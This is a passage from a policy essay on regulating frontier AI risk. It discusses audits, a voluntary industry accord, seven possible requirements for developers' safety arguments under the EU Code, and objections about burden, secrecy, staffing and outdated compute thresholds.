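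Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. Auditors who check whether a company followed its own framework would catch broken promises, and might have found that the classifiers weren't running on the contractor platforms. But to catch a margin that was too small from the start, they would also need a standard for margins or the authority to question them.

President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), described it as covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable, and a company could have all three in place and still report a risk estimate without a range.

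### Seven requirements regulators could impose

A regulator could require all of the following without first deciding how likely an AI catastrophe is:

| Requirement | Error it would catch | Who asks for it in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A range with every risk estimate | A single figure or word that hides large doubts | No law; the EU Code permits ranges |
| A decision rule fixed before testing, such as "the mean must be below the limit" | Choosing the most favourable number afterwards | The EU Code asks how providers will judge risk, but not which statistic they will use |
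| Sensitivity analysis of key assumptions | A conclusion that depends on one doubtful premise | No law; the EU Code asks providers to explain some assumptions |
| A margin with a justified size | Weak elicitation, measurement error and growth after the test | The EU Code, without a minimum size |
| Joint tests of safeguards | Common-cause failures | No law explicitly; the EU Code asks for tests under attack |
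| Conditions for withdrawal | A justification that no longer holds | The EU Code, in part |
| Independent review | Mistakes that the developer missed or had reasons to overlook | The EU Code, with exceptions; Illinois from 2028; the White House accord, voluntarily |

These requirements work better together, because a range is little help if the developer can decide afterwards which end to use. In the earlier hypothetical example, whether the same beliefs passed depended on using the median rather than the mean.

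A condition for withdrawing a model needs a trigger that someone can observe. "If the risk becomes unacceptable" is too vague, because the developer would have to judge again whether the risk is acceptable. Anthropic's expected limit on the share of days with an effective public jailbreak is much more useful. A regulator could require a developer to restrict a model when that share exceeds the figure in its safety argument, and to count days when the classifiers aren't running at all toward the share.

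The Code requires a provider that tries but fails to find a qualified outside evaluator to account for the additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Regulators could apply the same principle to the other rows. For example, a developer that hasn't tested its safeguards together would have to use a larger margin until it does.

If a regulator could add only one requirement to the Code, sensitivity analysis would be a good choice. It takes little extra work once a developer has written down its argument, and it shows outsiders which premise to examine. It doesn't help with hazards that nobody has listed, so regulators should also keep the safety margin and the layers of protection.

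### Objections

Developers may object here too that the estimates give false precision. The NRC partly agrees. It thinks risk assessments are too uncertain to be the only basis for decisions, so it also uses engineering judgement. But it still requires the calculation, because the operator has to reveal its assumptions to do it. A range as wide as Anthropic's for novel weapons doesn't look precise. The greater danger is that a regulator uses such a wide range to justify whatever it already wanted to do, which is a reason to set the decision rule before seeing the estimate.

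Objections about burden are stronger for some requirements than for others. Rerunning a calculation takes little time, but human trials and joint attacks on safeguards are slow. The AI Office's Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, which is a serious delay for a company that releases models every few weeks.

Regulators can limit the burden by requiring less of developers when the risk is far below the limit, as the NRC does. The Code also lets providers do less for a model that is no more capable than one they have already assessed. The older model must have been through the full process or have been on sale before the Code came out, which makes it harder for standards to slip through a chain of comparisons. A new frontier model won't qualify, but assessment effort should go to such models.

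A full account of a safeguard's weaknesses would help attackers, so some details have to stay secret. Providers that sign the Code give the AI Office unredacted reports, except where national security law requires redactions. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can remove sensitive details. The AI Office can therefore check the whole argument, but the public has to trust its assessment. A developer could also publish its decision rule, the size of its margin and whether the result passed, since none of these would help anyone build a weapon.

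The shortage of qualified staff may be the most serious practical problem. The chairs who oversaw the Code's safety chapter think the AI Office's AI safety unit should grow to 100 people. They praised its existing staff but warned that urgent deadlines left nobody responsible for following the frontier of AI development. They expected the safety chapter to apply to 5 to 15 providers. If each reported on one leading model every six months, the office would receive 10 to 30 updates a year, in addition to reports on new models. Thirty updates as long as Anthropic's August Risk Report would total about 5,600 pages.

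When the developer bears the burden of proof, the regulator doesn't have to do the analysis, but somebody still has to check it. A list of key assumptions would help a small team decide what to read first. Outside auditors could do more of the checking, although they recruit from the same small group of experts, and many of them will want the developers' business. The chairs recommend copying Britain's AI Security Institute, which pays more than government usually does and recruits directly from AI companies.

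Legal thresholds also go out of date. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. This threshold covered only a handful of models when the Act passed, but the chairs cite estimates that it will cover hundreds within a few years. They suggest raising it, adding criteria based on capabilities, and reviewing the Code about every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases.

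Legislators could put the procedure in the law and leave the numbers to guidance, which an agency can revise much faster. However, this flexibility also lets companies lobby the agency to loosen a threshold just before a release. To discourage this, the regulator could require companies to report results against both the old threshold and the new one, as Anthropic could have done for novel weapons.
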